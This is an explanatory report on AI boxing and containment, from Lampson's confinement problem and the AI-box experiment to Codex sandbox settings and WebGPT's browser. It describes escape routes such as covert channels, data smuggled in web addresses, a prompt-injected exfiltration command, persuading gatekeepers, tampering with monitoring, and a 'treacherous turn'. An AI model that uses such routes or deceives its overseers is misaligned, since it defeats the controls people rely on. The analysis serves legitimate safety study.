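# The AI boxing assumption and what happened to deployment practices

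## What it means to keep an AI in a box

AI boxing means running an artificial intelligence system so that it can affect the outside world only through a narrow, monitored channel. It is a form of capability control, which covers safety measures that limit what a system can do rather than shape its goals. For decades, writers on advanced AI applied the idea to machines that nobody had built. They imagined a system of human or greater intelligence on an isolated computer, debated whether it could persuade people to release it, and often treated an internet connection as the point where danger would begin. The systems that developers eventually built were language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to generate more text. From 2021 on, developers connected these models to web browsers, code interpreters and other software soon after building them.

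The older writers made several different claims, so whether this makes them wrong depends on which claim is meant. The vocabulary makes the claims harder to tell apart. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) uses "boxing", "containment" and "confinement" as synonyms, although "confinement" had a precise meaning in computer security long before anyone applied it to AI.

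### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who uses a program to process confidential data that the program's owner should not learn. For example, a user of a tax program today types in her income, which the firm that sells the program should not receive. Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox, wanted a way to run any such program, even a hostile one, so that it could not pass the data on. He accepted that some programs would stop working under these conditions. A program that calculates wrongly at least leaves the customer with wrong output, which she can use as evidence, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign.

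Lampson then listed the ways he could think of for a service to leak data. A service with memory can store the data and hand it over when its owner next calls. It can write to a file in the owner's directory, or send a message to another program that the owner controls. It can hide data in the bill, which the owner has to see, by using the last digits of the price to encode something about the customer. If the operating system stops one program from writing to a file while another reads it, the service can send one bit by holding a file open or leaving it closed, which the owner's program can test. He gave a short procedure for sending a stream of bits with three such files. A service can also vary how much it computes and how much it uses the disk, which changes the speed of the machine for everyone else. That signal is noisy and slow, but with a suitable code it can carry a reliable message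 as long as the effect is not zero.

Lampson called this last kind of route a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended to carry information. IAI's *The AI containment problem* gives a simple AI example, in which a system that controls its processor's cooling fan could use the fan to send Morse code.

Lampson judged total isolation, in which a confined program calls no other program, "quite impractical", because even sharing a processor or a disk involves the operating system, which is another program. He proposed instead that the confined program keep no memory between calls, and that any program it calls be either trusted or confined as well. The customer, not the service, must determine what goes into the remaining channels. For instance, she would work out the bill herself from published prices, and the service could accept or refuse it. For the covert channels, the operating system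 might have to slow the program down or generate meaningless disk activity to mask the signal. Lampson conceded that this could be inefficient, and that a customer willing to tolerate some leakage could settle for capping its rate. Lecture slides from Portland State University (2007) quote a 1975 reply by Lipner, who thought that closing the covert channel carried "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

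Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, applied the problem to AI and proposed a protocol that he hoped might delay the harm from a superintelligent system while people benefited from it. The problem is harder with AI. Lampson worried about secrets getting out, but a boxed AI might also act on the outside world or manipulate the person at the keyboard. Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, an encyclopedia-style entry on a site for safety researchers, covers two questions: can you stop the system from interacting with the world, and can you stop it from convincing you to let it out? Limiting the rate of leakage is also less useful with AI, because a learned agent may use even a tiny channel to leak whichever fact does the most damage, as Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*.

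### The settings of a box

The rest of this report uses the following terms. Tool use is when a model calls other software, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a mail service. The model writes a request, and a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving its result and continuing towards a goal. Retrieval means fetching documents and adding them to a model's input before it answers. A sandbox is a software environment that confines the code running inside it and often blocks or filters network access. An air gap means that a computer has no connection to outside networks. Prompt injection is text, planted in material a model reads, that makes the model follow an outsider's instructions.

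Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is a practical example of an AI in a box. *Sandlock* (2026) describes coding agents as alternating between reasoning and running commands that edit files, install packages, run tests and call network services. Each of these activities has its own limit, and a user can loosen one without loosening the others.

One such limit is on what the agent can read. In OpenAI's documented "read-only" mode, Codex can inspect files but cannot edit them or run commands without approval. When OpenAI's own staff use Codex, the agent may read web pages only from the company's stored copies, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. Fetching a stored page sends no request to the outside site, though the page can still contain planted text. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Network Security*, reports that the least restricted mode switches automatically to fetching pages live.

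What the agent can send is harder to determine. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a setting for the version of Codex that runs on the company's servers. The user can switch internet access off, or switch it on and restrict it to a list of approved domains. She can also limit the agent to the types of request that ask for information and block the types that submit it. Even a request for a page can send data, however, because the agent composes the address and can include data in it. Like Lampson's bill, the request is a channel that must stay open for the service to work and that can carry more than its purpose requires. The list of approved domains therefore provides much of the protection, because it determines who would receive any data in the address.

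Boxing also involves limits on the code the agent can run. In "workspace-write" mode, Codex can edit files within the project and run routine commands there. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* adds that the network stays off in this mode unless the user enables it. A third mode, "danger-full-access", removes the limits on both files and network. The same environment can also have internet access at first and lose it later. Vaughan notes that setup scripts, which run before the agent starts work, keep their internet access so that they can install what the project needs.

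An agent can communicate with both software and people. Codex can work through connected apps, but it must ask for approval before any action that the app labels as destructive. This safeguard depends on the app labeling actions correctly and on the user reviewing requests carefully. Anthropic, a rival developer, found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. The company now puts most of its engineering effort in this area into limiting what the agent can do, through sandboxes, virtual machines (simulated computers running inside real ones) and controls on outgoing traffic.

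Casual discussion leaves out memory more often than any other setting, although Lampson put it first among his rules and the Alignment Forum entry lists periodic memory resets among the ways to contain an AI. Limits on memory are hard to enforce for a coding agent. Even if the model starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, it can still read the files it edited yesterday, and deleting those files would also delete the work.

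These settings depend on one another. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes two boundaries for Claude Code, one around files and one around the network. The file boundary keeps a hijacked agent from altering sensitive system files. The network boundary keeps it from sending private data out or downloading malicious software. According to InfoQ (2025), Anthropic says the two have to work together. An agent that can read everything but send nothing is fairly safe, as is one that can send anything but has nothing private to read. The risk comes when an agent can both read private data and send it out. The programmer Simon Willison points to an example in OpenAI's documentation, in which a user asks Codex to fix a reported bug and the bug report contains a command that would send the latest code change to an outside server. The attack works only if the agent reads the report,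 runs the command and has a network connection, so preventing any one of these would stop it.

An air gap, which means cutting a system off from all networks, is mostly unavailable for an agent like Codex. *Sandlock* points out that such agents legitimately need to reach the language model itself, which usually runs on someone else's computers, as well as the servers that supply software packages and documentation. Even in a laboratory, where disconnection is feasible, Babcock and colleagues thought it insufficient on its own, because it does not stop an AI from corrupting the tests it is undergoing, interfering with the monitoring, or modifying the hardware so that some part of the AI persists.

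### Five claims in one phrase

"The boxing assumption" can stand for any of the following:

1. Developers should isolate powerful AI.
2. Developers will isolate powerful AI.
3. Connecting AI to the outside world is the main danger.
4. Isolation would fail against a system much smarter than the people guarding it.
5. Developers will not bother to isolate powerful AI.

When a company connects a capable model to the web, it refutes the forecast that developers will isolate AI and confirms the forecast that they will not bother. This has no direct bearing on whether developers should isolate AI or whether isolation would have worked. A writer can consistently recommend isolation, expect it to fail eventually and doubt that anyone will try it. Babcock and colleagues held the first two views. They agreed that containment "is not a long-term solution" but still wanted it for testing AI systems while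 researchers worked on making them trustworthy.

The claim that developers *should* isolate powerful AI is a recommendation, so evidence bears on it only by showing the benefits and drawbacks of isolation. Harm that travelled through a connection would count in its favour, particularly if the system could have done its job without the connection. Long use of connected systems with large benefits and little damage would count against it, as would signs that boxing gave people false confidence in a system that then did harm by other means. Which evidence is relevant also depends heavily on the recommendation's scope. Babcock and colleagues recommended containment for laboratory testing of human-level or smarter machines, so the good behaviour of a weaker chatbot with a search engine is poor evidence against their view. A LessWrong post, *Why isn't AI containment the primary AI safety strategy*,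 defends a much broader recommendation, which is therefore easier to test.

A forecast that developers *will* isolate powerful AI must specify a stage. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general models, might cut a model off from outside networks during training, inside its evaluation environment (the computers and networks where the developer or an outside tester tries the model out), or after release. Isolating the most capable models at one of these stages would support the forecast for that stage, and routinely connecting them would count against it. Staged release, in which a few vetted users get access before others, is a partial case because it restricts who can use the model but may not restrict what the model can access. Some apparent forecasts are conditional. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) expects "prudent" early research teams to test their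 creations heavily before use, and a careless team would not disprove that.

Calling connection the *main* danger compares it with other sources of danger. One version of the Alignment Forum entry reports a common proposal that a physically isolated and restricted AI "will be harmless" even if its aims are hostile. The best evidence would compare the same model with and without its connections. Serious incidents would support the claim if they depended on an outside connection and a tighter network setting would have prevented them. Serious harm from a system that only answered questions would undermine it, since a system can advise or persuade people without network access of its own. So would incidents among connected systems caused mainly by something else, such as the model's aims or a user's request. Connected systems that do no harm count against the claim only if they were capable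 of serious harm.

Many researchers thought isolation would fail against a much smarter system. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) cites a general consensus among researchers that nobody can maintain confinement successfully, and Babcock and colleagues quote Vernor Vinge's earlier judgement that it is "intrinsically impractical" in the long run. Babcock and colleagues also found that every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they examined had revealed critical security holes within the previous two years. They thought people could probably fix the holes that people are able to find, but that this gave no assurance against a smarter system.

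In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) proved that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program would harm people. Their proof uses a program that runs an arbitrary computation and then does harm if that computation finishes. To judge this program, the procedure would have to decide whether the computation finishes. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed no general procedure can solve. The argument is valid, but it covers less than the title suggests. It concerns all possible programs, while a guard may need to contain only one. It also concerns a guard who must predict harm in order to let harmless output through. Lampson's approach requires no such prediction because it blocks channels whatever the program was meant to do, but it gives up a lot of usefulness.

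Escapes that became more frequent as models became more capable, with boxes of constant quality, would support the expectation of failure, while boxes that held would count against it, at least over the range of capability people have tried. How a model escapes also matters. Defeating a defence that experts had checked and believed sound is much stronger evidence about a model's intelligence than using a connection somebody left open by mistake, which shows that the guards were careless. Until a system is much smarter than its guards, the record of escapes can show only a trend.

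Finally, the forecast that developers will not *bother* concerns motives as well as conduct. Babcock and colleagues foresaw one way this could happen, in which a container is secure but so irritating that a researcher breaks something critical to get round a limitation. Connected systems with few restrictions would fit the forecast, as would available safeguards that developers left switched off. Restrictions that a company maintains even though they are expensive or inconvenient would count against it. In an intermediate case, a developer considers isolation, judges the risk small for the model at hand and connects it deliberately. This looks much the same as neglect from outside, and telling them apart requires some record of what the developer weighed before connecting the model.

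## What was said before 2020: the AI-box experiment and the boxed oracle

People argued about confining a machine smarter than its keepers long before anyone could build one. Vinge (1993) gave an early version of the argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium that March. Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, expected superhuman intelligence within about thirty years and asked whether people could control it. Eric Drexler, best known for his writing on nanotechnology, had argued that they could, by holding such machines inside rules or physical confinement, examining their results, and using what was safe.

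Vinge replied that confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house with only a limited data link to captors who think a million times more slowly. He thought that over some years of your own time, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free.

The prisoner's speed is less of an advantage than it seems. At that ratio, ten years in the house last about five minutes outside, which gives the captors time to read perhaps one message. A fast mind could prepare each piece of advice at enormous length, but it would still have to wait for people to act on it. The argument therefore depends on the captors following advice they cannot fully assess. That is reasonable to expect, since there is little reason to build a machine whose advice nobody follows. Vinge also thought this was the easier case. He called a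 human-like mind running at high speed "weakly" superhuman, and suspected that a strongly superhuman one would differ in ways that are hard to describe.

### The AI-box experiment

People kept suggesting to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, that developers could seal an AI in hardware with a single channel to its programmers and release it once they were convinced it was safe. He conceded that this might work for an AI less intelligent than a human, but argued that a "transhuman" AI, one well beyond human intelligence, would persuade its keepers to let it out. When people answered that they could always say no, he offered to play the AI himself in a game. He and another player, the gatekeeper, would talk over a private text channel for at least two hours, and if the gatekeeper had not released him by the end, Yudkowsky would pay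 them.

Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and against David McFadzean in July 2002 for $20, and both let him out. On 6 July, Yudkowsky (2002) announced the two games in *AI-Box Experiments* on the Extropians mailing list, whose members discussed future technology. Hal Finney, another member, was amazed that anyone could change a firm mind in two hours. Yudkowsky replied that the game with McFadzean had lasted about four hours, because the AI player may continue for as long as the gatekeeper is willing to listen.

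The players had agreed beforehand only on secrecy and a minimum time. Yudkowsky wrote a fuller protocol afterwards and said he had kept to the AI player's half of it in both games. The AI player may lie and may argue by means that would normally be unethical, but may not offer the gatekeeper anything real, such as money after the game, or make real threats. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper truly decides to release the AI, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the right words does not count. The AI player also supplies the result of any test the gatekeeper runs inside the story, so a gatekeeper who demands a cure for cancer gets one that works within the story.

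The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed time and cannot walk away from the screen. Otherwise he may resist however he likes, including by arguing badly, dropping out of character or just repeating his refusal. He also decides any dispute about the rules. Yudkowsky required him to make his decision alone, without consulting friends or referring the question to a committee, real or imaginary.

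Yudkowsky (2008) reported three more games in *Shut up and do the impossible!*. People had begun to offer him thousands of dollars, in one case $5,000, if he could talk his way out. He checked that they could afford to lose the money, won the first game, lost the next two and then stopped. He wrote that he did not like the person he became when he started to lose. He won three of the five games overall, although popular accounts often mention only the two from 2002.

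Other people also ran the experiment. According to the Alignment Forum entry on boxing, Justin Corwin ran 26 trials with no time limit, and he and Yudkowsky were both released on "many - but not all" occasions. A player using the name Tuxedage won a game, wondered whether he had just been lucky, and then played the two highest bidders among his many challengers. He lost to both. One of those games lasted two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words. His fee for it was $300, and he would have received another $750 if he had won.

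### What a handful of secret games can establish

The games are decent evidence for the modest claim that people can be wrong to feel sure an AI could not persuade them to release it. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who advocated an AI box and said they could not imagine how even a transhuman AI would persuade them. If such people release a human who is only pretending to be an AI, their confidence was misplaced. Very few cases are enough to show this, and Yudkowsky claimed little more, describing the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence".

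These games do not show how often a gatekeeper would give in, because the players were not chosen at random. According to the Alignment Forum entry, Yudkowsky's opponents had approached him, while Corwin approached his own subjects. This avoids one kind of self-selection, but Corwin's subjects still had to agree to spend an evening on the game, and people who enjoy that sort of argument may be unusually easily persuaded by it.

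Yudkowsky's five games are too few to show that gatekeepers hold out when they have real money at stake. He won both of the games played for small stakes and only one of the three played for large stakes, but if three wins fell at random among five games, both small-stakes games would be wins 30% of the time. Tuxedage's two defeats fit the same pattern, but the people who bid most for a game may also be the people most determined to win it. Yudkowsky also thought that his later opponents, who played for the larger stakes, were mostly curious and did not sincerely hold the conviction he had set out to test.

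Secrecy creates a different problem. In a message of 9 July 2002, Yudkowsky explained that he did not want everyone to read the transcript and decide that they would not have fallen for it. This reason is partly fair, because a reader who is unmoved by one argument learns little about whether they would resist another that a clever opponent had chosen for them.

Yet without a transcript, nobody else can tell what persuaded the gatekeepers. The AI player might, for example, have argued that a victory for the AI would make people take the dangers of AI more seriously. That could persuade a gatekeeper to concede the game, but it would give a real guard no reason to open a real box. The ban on real-world considerations should exclude this argument, but only the two players know whether they obeyed the ban. Yudkowsky has said that he bribed nobody, used no clever trick, and "just did it the hard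 way".

Finney raised a related doubt on the mailing list. The gatekeepers had said that they were firmly committed, but he asked why they wanted to keep the AI in the box and what they imagined would happen if they changed their minds. He suggested that other people question the gatekeeper in public before the game, so that readers could judge the strength of the commitment without seeing the game. Yudkowsky liked the idea and added it to his page. Another member, Michael Wiik, called the experiment ridiculous because the AI player might be lying when he agreed to the protocol. Yudkowsky answered that the gatekeeper has the final say on violations and has to send the message admitting that he let the AI out. This deals with cheating by the AI player but does not help an outsider who distrusts both players, as at least one reader did. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread that Byzantine Laser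 opened on a role-playing game's forum, a participant who described himself as a scientist asked for any proof that the games had taken place. Another, who knew some of the people involved, vouched for their sincerity but wanted someone to run the experiment properly and publish it, so that academics could cite it as more than an anecdote.

The person playing the AI was only human, so his wins should worry anyone who plans to guard a much smarter machine, and his losses should offer them little reassurance. But the game also makes escape unusually easy, because a single gatekeeper can release the AI, talks to it for hours, and may not ask anyone for advice. The same forum thread contains a good counterexample: real prisoners presumably argue for their release all the time, and very few get out that way. Jails divide authority among many people, check their decisions and punish disloyal guards,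 and the therapists who talk to prisoners don't hold the keys to the cells. Yudkowsky listed versions with several gatekeepers as worth trying but had no time to run them.

The games are therefore evidence against a box with one persuadable guard, which several people had proposed. They do not show how well an organisation would do. They also did not test cables or networks, because Yudkowsky had ruled out every way of winning except persuasion.

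### From the prisoner to the oracle

Around 2010, academic writers were less interested in whether a boxed AI could persuade people to release it than in what people could safely get from it while it was confined. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher of mind David Chalmers distinguished constraints on what an AI values from constraints on what it can affect. The most ambitious constraint on what it can affect would be a "leakproof" simulated world, with no information passing in or out.

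Chalmers concluded that a perfectly leakproof arrangement is impossible, or at least pointless. People must observe the system to get anything from it, and once they do, information has left the simulation and begun to affect them. He still thought simulated worlds were a sensible place to start, because people could study how an AI behaved there before deciding how much contact to have with it.

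Roman Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the singularity*, which appeared in the same journal in 2012, took its title from Chalmers and its framework from Lampson. Yampolskiy suggested asking the machine only "safe" questions, roughly those that people could in principle answer without its help, so that they could check its replies. A machine limited to such questions would save people time, but they could not ask it the questions they most want to ask a superintelligence, which are the ones they cannot answer themselves.

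The fullest treatment is *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. It discusses the oracle, an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. An oracle is attractive because it appears to leave all other action to people. It could design a drug or assess a policy, and somebody else would decide whether to go ahead.

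The paper divided the difficulty into two problems. The containment problem is to keep the oracle from affecting the world except through its answers. The accuracy problem is to make those answers true and useful. Solving one does not solve the other. A perfectly contained oracle can still give an answer that is literally correct but badly misleading, and people who act on it will cause harm.

They then assessed three groups of controls:

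- Physical controls limit what the oracle can reach. Its operators isolate the machine, give it no control over other equipment, and install tripwires that shut it down if it does something forbidden.
- Epistemic controls limit what the oracle can learn and how it communicates. Operators might restrict its inputs and outputs, or run it inside a virtual world.
- Motivational controls try to give the oracle aims that make it safe. One idea is to have it care only about a limited region of space and a limited stretch of time, so that it has no reason to pursue large projects outside.

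The paper said that the physical methods "should be implemented in all cases". Its authors did not trust the box, but they had good reasons to want one. Isolation is comparatively well understood and does not conflict with anything else on the list. The epistemic controls mostly depend on it, because rationing an oracle's information achieves little if the oracle can fetch more. Many of the motivational controls also work better inside a box, where a mistake in specifying the oracle's aims can cause less harm.

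But an isolated oracle still gives people answers. If it understands its questioners, it might choose answers for their effect on them, and no physical barrier can filter out that effect without making the oracle useless. The paper raises the same worry here as Vinge and Yudkowsky. It also argues that the problem could arise before superintelligence, since operators could copy a machine of only human ability many times and run it much faster than a person thinks.

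"Thinking Inside the Box" also warns against naively relying on a virtual world. An intelligent system may work out that its world is artificial, and then its good behaviour there shows little about what it would do elsewhere. This also weakens the hope that Chalmers placed in simulations. The paper describes restrictions on space and time as more promising, but nobody knew how to define such limits precisely enough to program them. It calls the exercise "generally discouraging" but still recommends that research on highly intelligent AI explore the oracle model, on the grounds that the problems of accuracy and containment are strictly simpler than making an unrestricted AI safe. It ends by suggesting that superhuman AI might turn out to be "potentially survivable".

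### Was an internet connection the critical threshold?

These writers often mentioned an internet connection, usually as one of several ways a system could escape and sometimes as the most obvious one to close. None of them treated it as the single step that makes a safe system dangerous.

Vinge discussed the internet at length as a possible source of superhuman intelligence, and he was not worried about an AI getting onto it. He thought that large networks and their users might together "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence, with no laboratory or box involved. One of the research projects he recommended was using the worldwide internet as a combined human and machine tool. He judged that this project was progressing faster than any other on his list and might bring on the singularity first.

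Yudkowsky's 2002 protocol counts only voluntary release as a win. He gave examples of concessions that a real AI "could obviously use to get loose" but that would not win the game, including accepting a complicated blueprint from the AI and allowing it "input-only access" to an internet connection that can send arbitrary requests for web pages. Elsewhere on the page, he pointed out that with sufficiently lax security a real AI might need only a night janitor with a phone.

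The weakness is that even a request for a page can carry information out, as it can with OpenAI's coding agent, and Yudkowsky evidently thought that a transhuman AI would need no more than that. His is the clearest early statement that giving an AI a web browser would amount to opening the box, and developers later gave language models roughly this kind of access. But his claim was about a machine far more intelligent than any person, and he had conceded that a box might hold a lesser one. The fact that people have browsed the web safely with a weaker model therefore does not refute his claim.

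In a chapter drafted for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008), Yudkowsky (2006) gave the internet a different role. To show how quickly a very fast mind might affect the physical world, he sketched a scenario that relies partly on commercial services that accept orders online. He stressed that this was only what he had been able to think of, and that a smarter mind would presumably find something better. Removing the internet connection would therefore spoil that scenario, but not his argument that people cannot list all the scenarios in advance.

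Bostrom came closer to treating the network as decisive in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought these arguments to a wide audience. He distinguished physical from informational containment, and regarded keeping the system off communication networks as an obvious precaution, given what a superintelligence might do with an internet port. But he evidently did not think this was enough, since he also proposed a metal mesh around the machine to block radio signals and took seriously the chance that the AI would persuade its gatekeepers.

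Two later books describe an AI that is kept offline but can still read. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, opened *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story about a company whose powerful AI has no internet connection and learns from a stored copy of much of the web. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described an oracle that can read everything humanity has recorded, but only through a read-only connection with no direct access to the internet. This differs from the "input-only access" that Yudkowsky considered an obvious way out, because a machine that reads from a stored library, like Codex reading OpenAI's stored web pages, sends no requests to anyone outside.

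Nearly all of these authors would have advised against connecting a superintelligent machine to the internet, just as they would have advised against giving it robot arms, radio transmitters or credulous staff. They most consistently feared its conversations with the people it was supposed to help, a channel that no one could remove. An internet connection would make things worse by giving the system more reach and leaving people less time to react, which is a good reason to avoid one but not enough to call it the threshold.

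### Reliance, rejection and layers

Most safety researchers in this literature are best described as seeing boxing as one precaution among several, though Yudkowsky was close to dismissing it. A reader can also easily find support there for the opinion that researchers counted on boxing, or that they dismissed it.

In his chapter on global risk, he argued that the indispensable protection is an AI that does not want to hurt anyone. Without that, he thought, no additional defence deserves trust, because a system searching for ways around its own security will eventually find one. If a design is safe only while the box holds, the designers have already made a fundamental mistake and should build something else. This leaves some room for a box as a backup, but little reason to spend much effort on it.

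Bostrom shared the worry but drew a milder conclusion. He called capability controls temporary and auxiliary at best, because anyone who does not intend to confine a superintelligence forever must eventually get its motives right. He also explained that good behavior inside a box can mislead, since an AI with hostile aims has a strong reason to behave well while people decide whether to release it. He called the moment when such a system stops cooperating a "treacherous turn". Until then, a dangerous system may look the same as a safe one, so the test Yudkowsky's opponents had in mind, keeping the AI sealed until people are convinced it is safe, might lead them to release a dangerous one.

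Few people on either side of the boxing debate seem to have thought boxing worthless. In an online discussion of the AI-box game, one commenter wrote that he still supported some kind of boxing, as did almost everyone he had talked to about it at the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute. He expected it to work best with systems only modestly smarter than people, but thought it took little enough effort to be worth having for other systems too. He added that the game provided a little evidence but did not show boxing to be useless. Babcock and colleagues took a similar view in their guidelines on containment.

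Russell came closer than the other writers discussed here to recommending a boxed oracle as a plan, though he attached conditions. His oracle would answer only yes or no, or give a probability. He still saw serious difficulties. An oracle whose objective is to answer accurately and quickly has an incentive to obtain more computing power and to influence its questioners so that they ask easier questions. People have also never built a firewall that is secure against other people, let alone against a superintelligence. He thought it might help to restrict the oracle to logical or probabilistic calculation, so that mathematicians could verify that each conclusion follows from the information it had received. But the process that chooses which calculations to perform would still have its own incentive to seek more resources.

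Russell made the recommendation at a workshop his research centre held in 2018, in reply to a question about what he would do if he knew for certain that superintelligent AI would arrive within ten years. He said he would try to persuade developers to postpone general-purpose agents and build an oracle instead, while researchers worked on proving such systems safe. He argued that developers might accept this restriction because an oracle would still be worth trillions of dollars, and that controlling an oracle is almost certainly easier than controlling an agent that chooses its own actions in the world. Boxing would buy time, but only if developers agreed to it, and his argument that they might rests on the oracle's value rather than on fear of the alternative.

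Researchers disagreed about what the literature implied, as shown by an exchange on the forum LessWrong some time after the containment paper by Babcock and colleagues. One commenter claimed that everyone who had done useful work on oracles understood that disaster would follow if several organisations had an oracle for a long time. According to the commenter, the research was meant to find out whether one careful group could make the world safe if it alone had an oracle for perhaps six months.

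A second commenter, who had written papers on the subject, replied that this point was missing from the published work. Chalmers, Yampolskiy, Armstrong and his co-authors, and Babcock and colleagues all discussed whether containment is feasible, but as far as the commenter could find, none of them discussed what happens when other groups build the same machine and contain it less carefully. The commenter thought readers would conclude that successful containment is enough for a good outcome, and cited the conclusion of *Thinking Inside the Box*, which is pessimistic about every method it reviews but suggests that people might be safe if they could overcome the technical problems.

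The first commenter replied with a narrower claim about what the better researchers believed, a group that excluded Yampolskiy. The commenter admitted that this was hard to check, because nobody could have published such a view in an academic journal in the 2010s. It would have appeared on blogs or in private letters. Researchers also had a reason to keep quiet, because saying publicly that the only hope was for one well-meaning project to gain a decisive lead over everyone else would sound like asking to run the world. The critic found this plausible, and was all the more frustrated that popular discussion still focused on whether anyone can box a superintelligence, when there were much stronger arguments against relying on oracles.

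On the texts, the critic has the better case. A reader in 2012 could judge only what was in print, which on this account was an analysis of one machine and its keepers. But "containment would be enough" is a conditional statement, and *Thinking Inside the Box* plainly did not treat the condition as met. It described physical methods as insufficient and the alternatives as ranging from inadequate to dangerous. The paper's gap concerns machines that other people might build, a subject Vinge had at least touched on when he predicted that competition would favour unrestricted designs. The gap is serious because a laboratory can do everything the paper recommends and still have no influence over what its rivals connect.

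### Tegmark's recollection in 2023

By 2023 some people remembered the earlier discussion as more unanimous than it had been. In his *Time* essay *The "Don't Look Up" Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023), Tegmark described what he called the conventional wisdom of the past, which was not to teach powerful AI to write code, connect it to the internet, give outside programmers access to it, or start an arms race. He wrote that the industry had broken all of these rules.

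The item about the internet fairly summarizes the advice about superintelligent machines. Armstrong and his co-authors wanted physical isolation in every case, Bostrom considered it obvious that such a system should be kept off the networks, and Russell's oracle has no direct access to the internet. Yudkowsky thought even a read-only connection was dangerous. It would be hard to name a prominent safety researcher who recommended putting a superintelligence online before 2020.

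It is less accurate to say that experts had agreed on a rule about internet access. The nearest thing to a joint statement from those years is the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which researchers drew up in 2017 at a conference of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that Tegmark co-founded. The principles call for strict safety and control measures on AI systems that improve or copy themselves, and for avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons. They contain no rule about internet access, though they would have been the natural place to record one if experts had agreed on it.

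The word "powerful" also limits what Tegmark's list covers. By 2017 search engines, translation services and voice assistants had been running machine-learning systems online for years, and the writers discussed here did not ask anyone to disconnect them. Their advice was for machines at or beyond human intelligence, and they left it to developers to recognise when they had built one. None of them named a test score or a list of abilities at which a system should be taken offline. A company whose model was clearly less capable than a person in most respects could therefore have read all of these works, agreed with them, and connected its model to the web without thinking it had ignored their advice.

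## WebGPT, 2021: a language model is given a web browser

In December 2021 OpenAI announced WebGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that searched the web before answering a question. Its developers knew the literature on boxing, and *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a short discussion of the risks of live web access. That discussion also explains why they gave the model a browser anyway. These written reasons are useful because a decision to connect a model often looks like neglect from outside.

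The aim was to make the model more truthful. GPT-3 tended to invent facts when a question required obscure knowledge, and people found its answers hard to check. Quoting sources makes a model's answers easier to check. Jacob Hilton, who led the project, also hoped it would teach researchers something about controlling more capable systems. In an interview for *AI Safety Concepts Writeup WebGPT*, he said they wanted to be sure that models were not "saying false things or worse, deliberately trying to trick us".

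Facebook AI Research combined a language model with a search engine before OpenAI did. In July 2021, *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation* (Komeili, Shuster and Weston, 2021) described a chatbot that wrote its own search queries. One network read the conversation and wrote a query, and a second network read the five documents that came back and wrote the reply. The researchers trained both on 8,614 conversations between paid workers, with one worker in each conversation able to search the web. The chatbot did better than versions without search, according to both automatic measures and human judges.

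In these experiments the Facebook model sent only a search query to the live internet. Bing returned a list of addresses, and the researchers looked up the text of those pages in a stored copy of the web. The model could not choose which page to open next. Apart from the query, this is close to the offline library that Tegmark and Russell had imagined for their fictional and hypothetical machines. WebGPT went further, because it chose which pages to open and received them live.

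### How the model used the browser

WebGPT worked entirely in text. At each step, a surrounding program gave the model the question, the current part of the web page, and a summary of what it had done so far. The model output a command, and the program carried it out and started the next step. The summary was the model's only memory of earlier steps.

One question in the paper is why people decided that certain words are "bad". To answer a question like this, the model first wrote a search query. The program sent the query to Bing and displayed the results as a simple page with numbered links. When the model chose a link, a script fetched the page and reduced it to plain text. The model could then scroll, look for a phrase, return to the previous page or search again.

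To quote a useful passage, the model issued a command, and the program saved the passage with the page's title and domain. Browsing ended when the model issued a command to stop or reached a limit, which was 100 actions in the main tests. The program then gave the model the question and the saved quotations, and the model wrote an answer. The answer about bad words cited pages from Vermont Public Radio, the University of Virginia and the language-learning company Babbel.

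The program ignored anything the model wrote that wasn't a valid command, but counted it towards the limit. It also removed links to Reddit and Quora, and withheld any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question or the reference answer. These filters were there to keep the model from copying answers to the test questions, not to protect the outside world from the model.

### Training from demonstrations and preferences

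At first, GPT-3 could not produce the commands needed to use this browser, so OpenAI hired contractors to answer questions with a graphical version of it and recorded what they did. The contractors produced about 6,000 demonstrations, which took around 15 minutes each. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a section of Reddit where people ask for simple explanations. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to predict the command the contractor had issued at each step, a method called behaviour cloning.

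A model trained this way mostly learns to be as good as the people it copies. To help the model surpass them, the researchers collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which a contractor read two answers to the same question and said which was better. Contractors checked whether each claim was supported by a reliable cited source or was common knowledge, which is much easier than researching the topic themselves.

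The researchers used most of these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that scores each answer. If answers A and B score *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))), so a one-point lead corresponds to a chance of about 73%.

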